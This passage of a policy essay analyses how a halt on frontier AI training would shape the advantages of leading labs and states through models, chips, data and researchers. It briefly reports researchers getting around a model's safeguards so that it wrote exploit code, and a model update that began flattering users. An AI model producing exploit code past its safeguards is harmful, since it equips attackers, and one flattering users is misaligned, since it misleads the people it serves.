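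The exemption for old models might not hold today, though. Scher and colleagues would have governments control inference too once AI begins to automate AI research. If Amodei is right that this has begun, a halt agreed now might have to restrict the strongest existing models. The restrictions would fall mainly on the companies that own those models and take away part of the benefit the exemption gives them.

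### Keep, withdraw, share or open

The MIRI draft and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* both let owners keep their old models, and both set the same limits on training. The second text is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It allows a 15-member council to authorise larger runs by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In the MIRI draft, a technical body grants exceptions, and the United States or China can veto them. Either system could let followers train up to the level of the models that the leaders kept, but neither text gives this as an example of a permitted purpose.

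The strictest alternative would be to withdraw the old models, as the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite suggest. To defend a limit below the current maximum, they refer to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and to the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Both treaties made the leading powers give up weapons they already had, so the equivalent for AI would be to retire every model above the limit, but the MIRI draft doesn't ask for this.

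There are good reasons not to withdraw existing models. Nobody can recall open-weight models, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so a withdrawal would work only on closed ones. The best open-weight models would then be the best that anyone could lawfully sell. That would leave companies roughly level, but hundreds of millions of people would lose tools they use. Companies could also cheat easily by hiding copies of their models.

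Another option is to give the followers copies of the leaders' weights, which would close the gap immediately. It would also spread any dangers the models pose, since recipients could remove the safeguards and nobody could take the copies back. People who support a halt because AI is dangerous are unlikely to want more companies and governments to hold a model like Mythos 5. Under the MIRI draft, when the technical body tests a new model, other countries get access only if the owner agrees.

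The remaining option is to let the owner keep the weights but require it to sell access on the same terms to every customer in a participating country, including its rivals. Governments have long imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. The owner would keep the income and its rivals would still have no equal model of their own, but they could build products on the owner's model and learn from its outputs. Owners would still have to refuse dangerous requests and might use this as a pretext to turn rivals away, so an outside body would have to review refusals.

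If a halt sets a cap below the leaders' existing models, equal access seems to me the best of these options. It addresses the worst effect of letting the leaders keep those models, their power to decide who may use them, without spreading dangerous weights. But it would have to bind governments as well as companies, as governments' recent actions have shown.

### Who can be cut off

In September 2025, Anthropic became the first American AI company to turn away customers because they were Chinese-owned, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The company already refused to serve customers in China and certain other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from those countries were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred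 companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in a restricted region. Its reason was that the laws of countries such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. In December, Chhabra told senators that Anthropic was still the only frontier company with such a ban.

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed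 available.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a commercial product, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it also reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

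Access returned in stages, starting with American institutions. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said at the time that it was still working with the government to give Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad.

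*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and a significant amount of compute for testing and research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

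The June order was a security measure, not an attempt to gain a commercial advantage, but it showed that the American government can withdraw a leading model from the rest of the world within hours. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

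All of this happened without a halt, so a halt would not create the power to deny access. But it could prevent the usual response, building a substitute. China is the best example of that response. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Dawn, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products are unavailable there, and that their absence spurred the growth of Chinese models. Denying access therefore tends to create a rival in the long run, a risk the government has to accept. If a halt capped new models below the leaders' current ones, a customer that lost access could no longer train an equal, and the government could cut customers off at less risk to its own companies.

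A halt would matter most to states that could otherwise build a substitute for the leading models. Chatham House, a London think tank, writes that most developing countries have no frontier AI of their own and depend on technology from the United States or China. These countries would not have trained a rival to Fable 5 anyway, so a halt would take little from them. It might even help them, because if the race continued, the best models would move further ahead of the open-weight ones that nobody can withhold, and losing access to the best models would hurt more each year.

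The designers of a halt might also use access to models to pressure countries into joining. Scher and colleagues suggest that their coalition could, if necessary, ban countries outside the agreement from using AI models over the internet. A country without its own developer would then have to accept the agreement to keep services it already relied on. Chatham House finds that anxiety about access to frontier technology already reduces middle powers' appetite for strict rules. If the leading states can threaten that access, a dependent country's signature is weak evidence that it thinks the halt is fair. Guaranteeing equal access for all members would make joining much more attractive.

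### Open weights, prices and switching

Open-weight models are the most dependable of several forces that would wear down the leaders' advantage during a halt. Anyone with enough chips could keep running the models published before the halt, whatever Washington or a company decided. A trailing company with a strong closed model would also have a reason to publish it, to attract users and hurt the leaders' business. The MIRI draft limits training, research and chips, so it seems to allow this. But a halt would also stop new training from producing better open-weight models, which have kept the gap with closed models small.

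Prices for a given level of ability have fallen very quickly. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of input to GPT-4 (a token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). In July 2024 it charged 15 cents per million for GPT-4o mini, whose answers users tended to rate at least as highly. Better methods, better chips and competition all contributed to the fall.

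A halt on the MIRI model would slow the fall in prices that comes from greater efficiency. The draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into algorithms that make finished models run better. But competition would continue. Several sellers can offer the same open-weight model at close to the cost of running it, and no company could charge much more for its own model than the improvement over the best open-weight alternative was worth to the customer. A leader's income would then depend on the customers who needed its extra ability. That income may or may not amount to a cartel's profit.

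Switching between suppliers is technically fairly easy. Most models take in text and return text, so a developer can often try another one by changing a few lines of code, and some products choose between several models automatically. Anthropic does this among its own models. When its safeguards block a request to Fable 5, it sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. The main work in switching is checking that the new model behaves well enough, which is quick for a chatbot but takes longer at a bank.

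The June order accidentally tested what happens when customers are forced to switch, because it removed a leading product overnight. Many other models could do the task that prompted the order. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. But Anthropic was trying to show that the task was harmless, so this was a case where substitutes were likely to exist.

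The experiment was also too short to measure customer loyalty. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a product that depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. For a week after Fable 5 returned, the company let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, then charged extra. That looks more like rationing a popular product than trying to win customers back.

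Chinese customers provide better evidence that substitutes are imperfect. Companies with Chinese owners could choose from many cheap and capable Chinese models in 2025, yet Anthropic said they kept finding ways around its rules to use Claude. Some probably wanted Claude's outputs for distillation, but the rest must have thought Claude was enough better to be worth the trouble.

Customers often switch AI companies because a rival has released a better model, and the lead among the top American companies has changed hands every few months. A halt would mostly remove this reason, and rivals would have to compete on price, reliability and terms of access. This would help the company that was ahead when the halt began, because no rival could win its customers with a better model. But customers would also have time to build systems that work with several models, and foreign customers have had a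 strong reason to do so since June 2026.

I expect the advantage from existing models would shrink for ordinary uses during a long halt, as customers moved to cheaper models that were good enough. It would last longest among customers who need the best model available. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. When American institutions regained access to it on 26 June, the foreign organisations in Project Glasswing that were still waiting could not have bought a model as good at this work elsewhere.

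## Installed computing power

Running a model takes chips, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. A halt to training would leave them there, still running existing models, so a lead in chips would probably outlast a lead in models. How long the chip lead lasted would depend mainly on whether the rules let everyone else buy chips.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the latest country figures, used customs records to trace where AI chips went. It estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States therefore has about seven times as much as China, and the rest of the world has less than a fifth of the total.

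Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published in April, estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about half the figure above. That estimate counts chips by owner, not by location, and leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) Since sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to somewhere between 7% and 13%. This is compatible with the higher figure, but the margin of error is large.

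Smuggling is hard to measure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A US Federal Reserve staff note (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

H100-equivalents are also an imperfect unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate. This ignores memory and the speed at which chips communicate, which both matter a great deal for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips are much better at running agents than their share of raw compute suggests. American companies buy most of these chips, so the American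 lead in inference is probably larger than seven to one.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and other cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

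| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between AI research, advertising and cloud customers. The figures don't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing power, but they show that Anthropic had less than OpenAI.

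The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total running in data centres at about 16 million, assuming a chip takes three months to install, so the five used well under half. Much of the rest probably runs weaker language models, open-weight models and systems that choose what people see on social media.

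### What a training cap takes away

A cap on the size of training runs makes most of this compute useless for training. At a cautious 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a thousand H100s would finish the largest run permitted by the MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP, in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues make the more generous assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, which gives about 12 days.

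A country with 10,000 chips could finish the same run in three days, or do ten such runs in a month, but it would not be allowed to train a model ten times as large. Running several versions and keeping the best would help a little, but the draft allows only approved methods in runs of this size, so there would be little to discover. At the price Scher and colleagues give, a thousand H100s cost about $31 million in 2025, which dozens of countries and many companies could afford. OpenAI's entire fleet could in principle finish the run in 24 minutes, but OpenAI would not be allowed to do a larger one next.

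During a halt, chips can still run finished models, and ten times as many chips can do ten times as much work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, a country with 1,000 chips could run 125 copies and a country with 10,000 could run 1,250, with each copy doing a job such as writing software or answering customers.

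Ten times as many AI workers would not produce ten times as much value, since the most useful jobs get done first and people have to supervise some of the work. But reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer, as Barnett points out, so a country with more chips could get better results from the same model. It could also use its existing models to generate training data for a permitted run. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so operations used to generate data would apparently not count towards the limit, although the list of approved methods could exclude the practice.

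Without a halt, the country with more chips would have the same advantage in inference and could also train larger models. A training cap therefore reduces the value of a lead in chips, but by less than a reader might infer from the 29-day example alone.

### Where the training chips would go

Developers could quickly switch most of their research and training chips to serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research, including training. If the other four developers split theirs the same way, a complete halt would free about 3 million H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the AI compute then running worldwide.

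The AI Futures Project has the most concrete proposal for directing these chips. Its main version would require a developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check this split. Raising the customer requirement to 100% would amount to a pause, because a company would have to leave idle any chip not serving customers.

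The 70% rule would raise the compute OpenAI uses to serve customers from about 870,000 H100-equivalents to 1.2 million, based on its chips at the end of 2025. Safety research would get about 436,000 and capability research, at 5%, about 87,000. SpaceXAI's 5% for capability research would be about 31,000. If every company followed the same percentages, one with three times as many chips would still have three times as much research compute, though the absolute difference would be much smaller.

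The share of compute set aside for safety research needs a special rule, because auditors would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from this compute. A company that used it to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. The rule would also help followers, who could read work done on the leaders' chips. The AI Futures Project would start the share at about 5%, in case companies did use it to improve their models, and raise it once the system worked.

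Companies could get around the customer share requirement by having an outside firm generate training data on their models and sell it back, so the proposal forbids buying such data or training on customers' conversations. It does not stop companies from stockpiling data beforehand or finding more efficient ways to run their models.

A rule that directs chips to serving customers favours companies that already have many customers. A follower with a large data centre and an unpopular model would struggle to fill it, but could rent the chips to someone else. In 2026, without a halt, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A halt would probably produce more such deals. The popular model would gain users and the follower would earn rent, although the capacity freed by the halt would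 push rents down. Tight supply had raised chip rental prices by about 30% in the months before the SpaceXAI deal.

Chips might also sit idle because inspectors cannot tell how they are being used. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off AI hardware whenever inspectors cannot reliably check its use. The AI Futures Project thinks a hurried international pause might force each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, but that modifying the chips in advance to run only inference would avoid this. A country with seven times as many chips would lose seven times as much computing power in a shutdown, so the United States has a strong interest in developing good inspection methods before any halt begins.

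### Ageing and replacement

Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of AI chips at "typically only a few years". Without a halt, a chip often becomes obsolete before it breaks, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If a halt also slowed chip design, as the MIRI draft would, old chips would stay competitive until they wore out, which would help whoever already had the most.

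Installed computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Installations that year were 2.7 times those of 2024, which implies that about nine-tenths of the stock was less than two years old. If a halt banned replacement and chips lasted five years, nearly all of this computing power would wear out in 2029 and 2030. The American lead would then shrink in absolute terms, though everyone would lose AI services they relied on.

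Few proposals would stop production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if tracking them proves impossible, but their draft lets factories keep producing under inspection. The governing council may limit annual output to a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth.

If a halt allowed chips to be replaced, the countries and companies that control chip production would determine who stays ahead. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google's own chips account for nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on these processors. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth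 memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

China's own chip industry is far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. According to Barnett, China could not replace the missing chips quickly, since new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

The MIRI draft would keep chipmaking roughly where it is. Members could sell one another chips with a presumption of approval, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any transfer of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a country could build up a chip industry as a member and then withdraw. That is a good security reason, but a country that joined without advanced factories would depend on imported chips for as long as the halt lasted.

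### Tracking chips or freezing their number

Some proposals would limit the number of chips as well as track them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a global registry of chips with production quotas, export controls and limits built into the hardware. Unlike tracking alone, a strict quota would stop the world's stock of chips from growing.

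The table below shows the positions of the United States and China two years into a halt, with the United States starting at 72 units of compute and China at 10. It does not account for hardware wear.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number frozen, with replacement | 72 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Tracking, and both double their stock each year | 288 | 40 | 7.2 |
| Tracking, but export controls let China double only once | 288 | 20 | 14.4 |
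| Tracking, world stock doubles each year, China buys 25% of new chips and the United States 60% | 252 | 85 | 3.0 |

A freeze would lock in the American lead in computing power, because China could not buy more chips to close its one-to-seven disadvantage. It would also favor anyone who bought chips before the deadline. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile compute, and American companies are in the best position to do so quickly.

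Under tracking, the result depends on trade. American export controls now keep many of Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei is far behind, so continued development might well look like the third row. For trade between members, the MIRI draft would replace those controls with a presumption that sales go ahead. China could then buy the chips the controls now block, which makes the fourth row possible. The United States would hold a veto over the technical body's approvals and might use it. If it didn't, tracking would narrow the gap in compute faster than racing would.

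Leading companies would have less protection than leading states. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a rival with money could outbid them even if the total number of chips were fixed. In this respect, a freeze would mostly benefit the cloud companies that own the chips, which could charge more each year as demand for AI services rose and supply did not.

### Compute overhang

Chips that accumulate during a halt can also be used for training when it ends. Compute overhang is the gap between the compute developers use to train models and the compute they could use if nobody stopped them. A large overhang could allow a very sudden jump in capability.

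The argument became prominent in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarised. Nobody in the debate defended a simple six-month pause, partly because of overhang. AI improves through better methods and better hardware, and a pause on training would slow progress in methods a little but would not slow progress in hardware. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use all the hardware they had gained, and six months of progress would arrive at once. Gradual progress seems safer because researchers can find and fix problems in one system before they build a much stronger one.

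There is enough hardware for a leap. A tenth of China's compute at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. In 90 days those chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, or 600 times the MIRI limit. A tenth of America's chips could perform over 4,000 times the limit in the same period. Stopping chip production would not remove this capacity, because chips reassigned to inference can be returned to training.

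It is less certain whether developers could use all this computing power at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a company that resumed large training runs would return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. If engineers learn from each large run how to do the next, they would have to do the runs in order. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments have rarely banned progress in a technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper.

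Another reply is that a halt would weaken demand for chips, so fewer would accumulate. The effect would probably be modest at first. Research and training by the five leading developers used only about a fifth of the world's AI compute, by the estimate above, and their customers would want some of the chips that a halt freed. But companies also build data centres because they expect better models, and some of that spending would stop.

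Chips also wear out, which limits the build-up. If production stayed at its 2025 level of about 13 million H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at around 65 million, roughly three times what sellers had delivered by the end of 2025. It would stay there however long the halt lasted, although better designs could make each chip more powerful. A production quota would therefore limit the overhang as well as the American lead.

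If a halt ended suddenly, whoever had the most chips would gain the most. In the example based on Gan's model, if a follower had caught up under a common cap and both sides then resumed at their pre-halt speeds, the gap would grow from zero to 4.8 units within a year, compared with 6 before the halt. A common cap that equalized models but not chips would therefore remove the lead only temporarily.

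Governments could avoid much of this by raising the cap in steps. If they tripled it every six months, starting from 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of China's 2025 compute would be enough to train at the cap for almost three years. During that time, the United States' extra chips would not let it train a larger model than China could, and each step would give researchers six months to study the new models before anyone built stronger ones. The United States could still use its spare chips for experiments, so governments would have to relax the limits on research just as gradually.

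Lifting the cap in steps only works while both the United States and China remain in the agreement, and under the MIRI draft either country can veto any change to the cap. The AI Futures Project worries more about a collapse, in which the unused compute, which it calls "dry tinder", could lead to very fast progress. Its own plan for an international slowdown includes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. If an agreement collapsed, the country with seven times as many chips would have much less to fear from the resulting race, and so it has less reason to preserve the agreement.

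## Data, researchers and know-how

A company's chips would determine how large a training run it could start when a halt ended. The quality of the new model would also depend on the company's data and staff, and both would change during the halt.

### What a company learns from its users

A company can learn where its model fails from how people use it. A programmer who asks for a piece of code may accept the answer, edit it or ask again, and each reaction indicates how good the answer was. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, leave more detailed records. When an agent repairs a program and then runs the program's tests, the record includes both the repair and the test results that can be used to grade it.

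A company can use these records to train its existing model a little further, so that the model imitates the attempts that succeeded. It can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, show it examples of similar jobs that went well, or build a tool for a step that agents often get wrong.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow nearly all of this, since runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Training on one token takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use, so a run of 10^22 FLOP on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time could cover about 17 billion tokens. That is about eight million conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or 170,000 agent sessions of 100,000 tokens. A company could repeat such runs unless the inspectors added them together. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, it would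 have to show the inspectors its training data, but the draft's clause on restricted research, Article VIII, lists training methods and chip design and does not list data collection.

A stricter halt could forbid any change to the weights of existing models. The AI Futures Project's pacing plan includes a narrower rule against training on customers' conversations. Either rule would be hard to enforce on small training runs, since Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could do 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Neither would stop a company from improving the instructions and tools it gives its models.

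The best-known evidence of the value of such data is from 2022, when OpenAI adapted GPT-3 to follow instructions. It used tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from its customers, and paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of an adapted model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Adapting the full-sized model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of what its original training had taken and half the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. But the original GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so later rounds of feedback probably add much less.

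A more recent example comes from the code editor Cursor. In September 2025 its developer reported that it had continually trained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This is a large gain on one narrow task, made by a company that was not a frontier developer. The company that deals with the customer collects the data, and it has often built its product on someone else's model.

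User data can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

None of these cases shows usage data raising a model's general ability by much. Such data mostly teaches a model what its users want and how to do the tasks they often give it. A well-funded follower can hire people to produce similar data, as OpenAI did, and a few tens of thousands of examples can make a difference. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not train on business customers' data unless the customers agree, which excludes much of the most valuable material.

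The leaders' advantage from usage data would therefore probably grow slowly during a halt, mainly in long professional tasks that contractors can't easily imitate. It would matter more than it does now, because new, larger models would no longer arrive every few months and make the small improvements from usage data irrelevant.

### Where the researchers work

Nobody publishes a census of frontier researchers, but Scher and colleagues made a rough count in 2025 from the contributor lists that companies release with their models.

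| Company and model | Named contributors |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 168 |

These lists add up to 2,708 people, four-fifths of them at American companies. Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists, so Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top companies at about 5,000. The proportions are less reliable than the total, because each company decides for itself whom to credit and the lists come from different years. The lists also show who employs people rather than where they work, and Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London.

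The best 2026 figure is the 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If most of them were researchers, a large minority of the people whose work a halt would restrict had already asked for the tools to slow that work down.

Far fewer people can lead a frontier training run. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of compute to develop a frontier model. A follower might therefore gain a lot by hiring a handful of them.

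China depends less on such hires than it once did. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, but most of them had returned to China.

### What a halt would do to them

The MIRI draft would make some of these people's present work illegal. Article VIII restricts research on general-purpose training methods that would make models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. A division of the agreement's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. The ban extends to anyone who helps, including by funding, hosting,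 supervising, teaching or publishing.

Since the draft exempts work on particular applications, many researchers could stay with their employer and change projects. This would favour companies that earn enough from existing models to keep their research teams together on permitted work. A start-up that had raised money on the promise of a better model would have nothing to sell and would lose its staff. At the end of a long halt, the leaders might be the only companies that still had experienced teams.

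Other researchers would leave the field, and some would emigrate. A country outside the agreement could let them continue their work, but it would struggle to get chips for them, because members would normally refuse to sell it any. Each member government would have to punish prohibited research on its own territory, and the draft addresses the case of a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Article IX also provides for interviews by American and Chinese officials and for monitoring where former researchers work.

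Scher and colleagues also propose paying researchers to keep them out of prohibited work, as the International Science and Technology Center did. Governments set up the center in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. In 1992, the United States also passed a law offering up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. A leading state that copied this law during an AI halt could attract researchers from poorer members of the agreement, even if they couldn't do frontier research until the halt ended.

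The bans on teaching and publishing would slow the spread of knowledge, which would hurt followers more than leaders. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to a smaller company could use only the knowledge that was not prohibited, and might break the law by explaining the rest to her new colleagues. Leaders would keep their unpublished methods.

The inspections would have the opposite effect. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all its training code, and the body would share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments. The draft forbids their inspectors from taking data away, but they would remember what they saw. An American company that wanted to use a secret method in a large run would have to reveal it to Chinese officials. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. For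 China, such leaks would partly make up for the loss of published research. A small company in either country would gain nothing unless the technical body published its list of approved methods in enough detail to learn from.

### Whether know-how decays

If skills fade when nobody uses them, a halt could erode the leaders' advantage even if no rule required it. In the classic study of this possibility, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is held by people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Explicit knowledge, as they define it, can be written down, stored and copied (*Learning to Build the Bomb*, Physics Today). They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb,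 and anyone who wanted one later would have to go through something like the original invention again.

As part of the historical evidence, the version of the study in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* recounts that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because practical tasks such as casting explosives without cracks turned out to be so hard.

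Countries that tried to copy the result had similar trouble, even when they had a design or experienced scientists. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to build their own, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain needed five years, though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design and took several years to master it.

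The rest of the evidence comes from interviews with designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory. By the 1980s their computer programs were up to a million lines long, but they considered a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield pretty good. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and given up. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

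MacKenzie points out weaknesses in this evidence. Some designers were arguing against a test ban, so they had a reason to stress how much they needed practice, although designers who favoured a ban also believed in tacit knowledge. Most of the programmes had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so a programme's length does not show how long the design work took. Followers also had an advantage over the Americans because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

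Frontier AI has some of the same features. Only a few people can lead a large training run, and much of what they know is how to judge things like which results from a small experiment will hold at a thousand times the scale, or why a run on tens of thousands of chips has gone wrong. During a halt, they could not practise on large runs.

But the comparison fails in other ways. Warheads built to the same design differ slightly because materials and workmanship vary, whereas a copy of a model's weights is exact and works without the people who trained it. A company can also store the training code, the data and the records of failed experiments, and run the code again years later. MacKenzie himself remarks that it is much easier to copy a computer program than to write it. Software does go out of date, and code written for one generation of chips may need a lot of work to run on the next, but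 existing models can do much of that work. If Amodei is right about how much AI already contributes to AI research, some of the leaders' know-how is now in the weights.

AI researchers can also practise on small training runs, which are cheap and would stay legal under a halt. A new generation could therefore learn the ordinary craft of training models, though perhaps not the newest methods.

Followers in AI have copied much faster than Soviet physicists did. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well on several tests of mathematics and programming. Part of the difference is that DeepSeek did not have to build the equivalent of a plutonium industry, but four months is so much shorter than the Soviets' four years that know-how in AI must also be easier to recreate.

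A halt of two or three years would erase little of this knowledge, because most of the researchers would still be working nearby and the records would be intact. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. Over that time the researchers would retire and the leaders would lose their advantage in judgement, though they would keep their archives. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. A halt that let companies keep their chips and income would dismantle very little.

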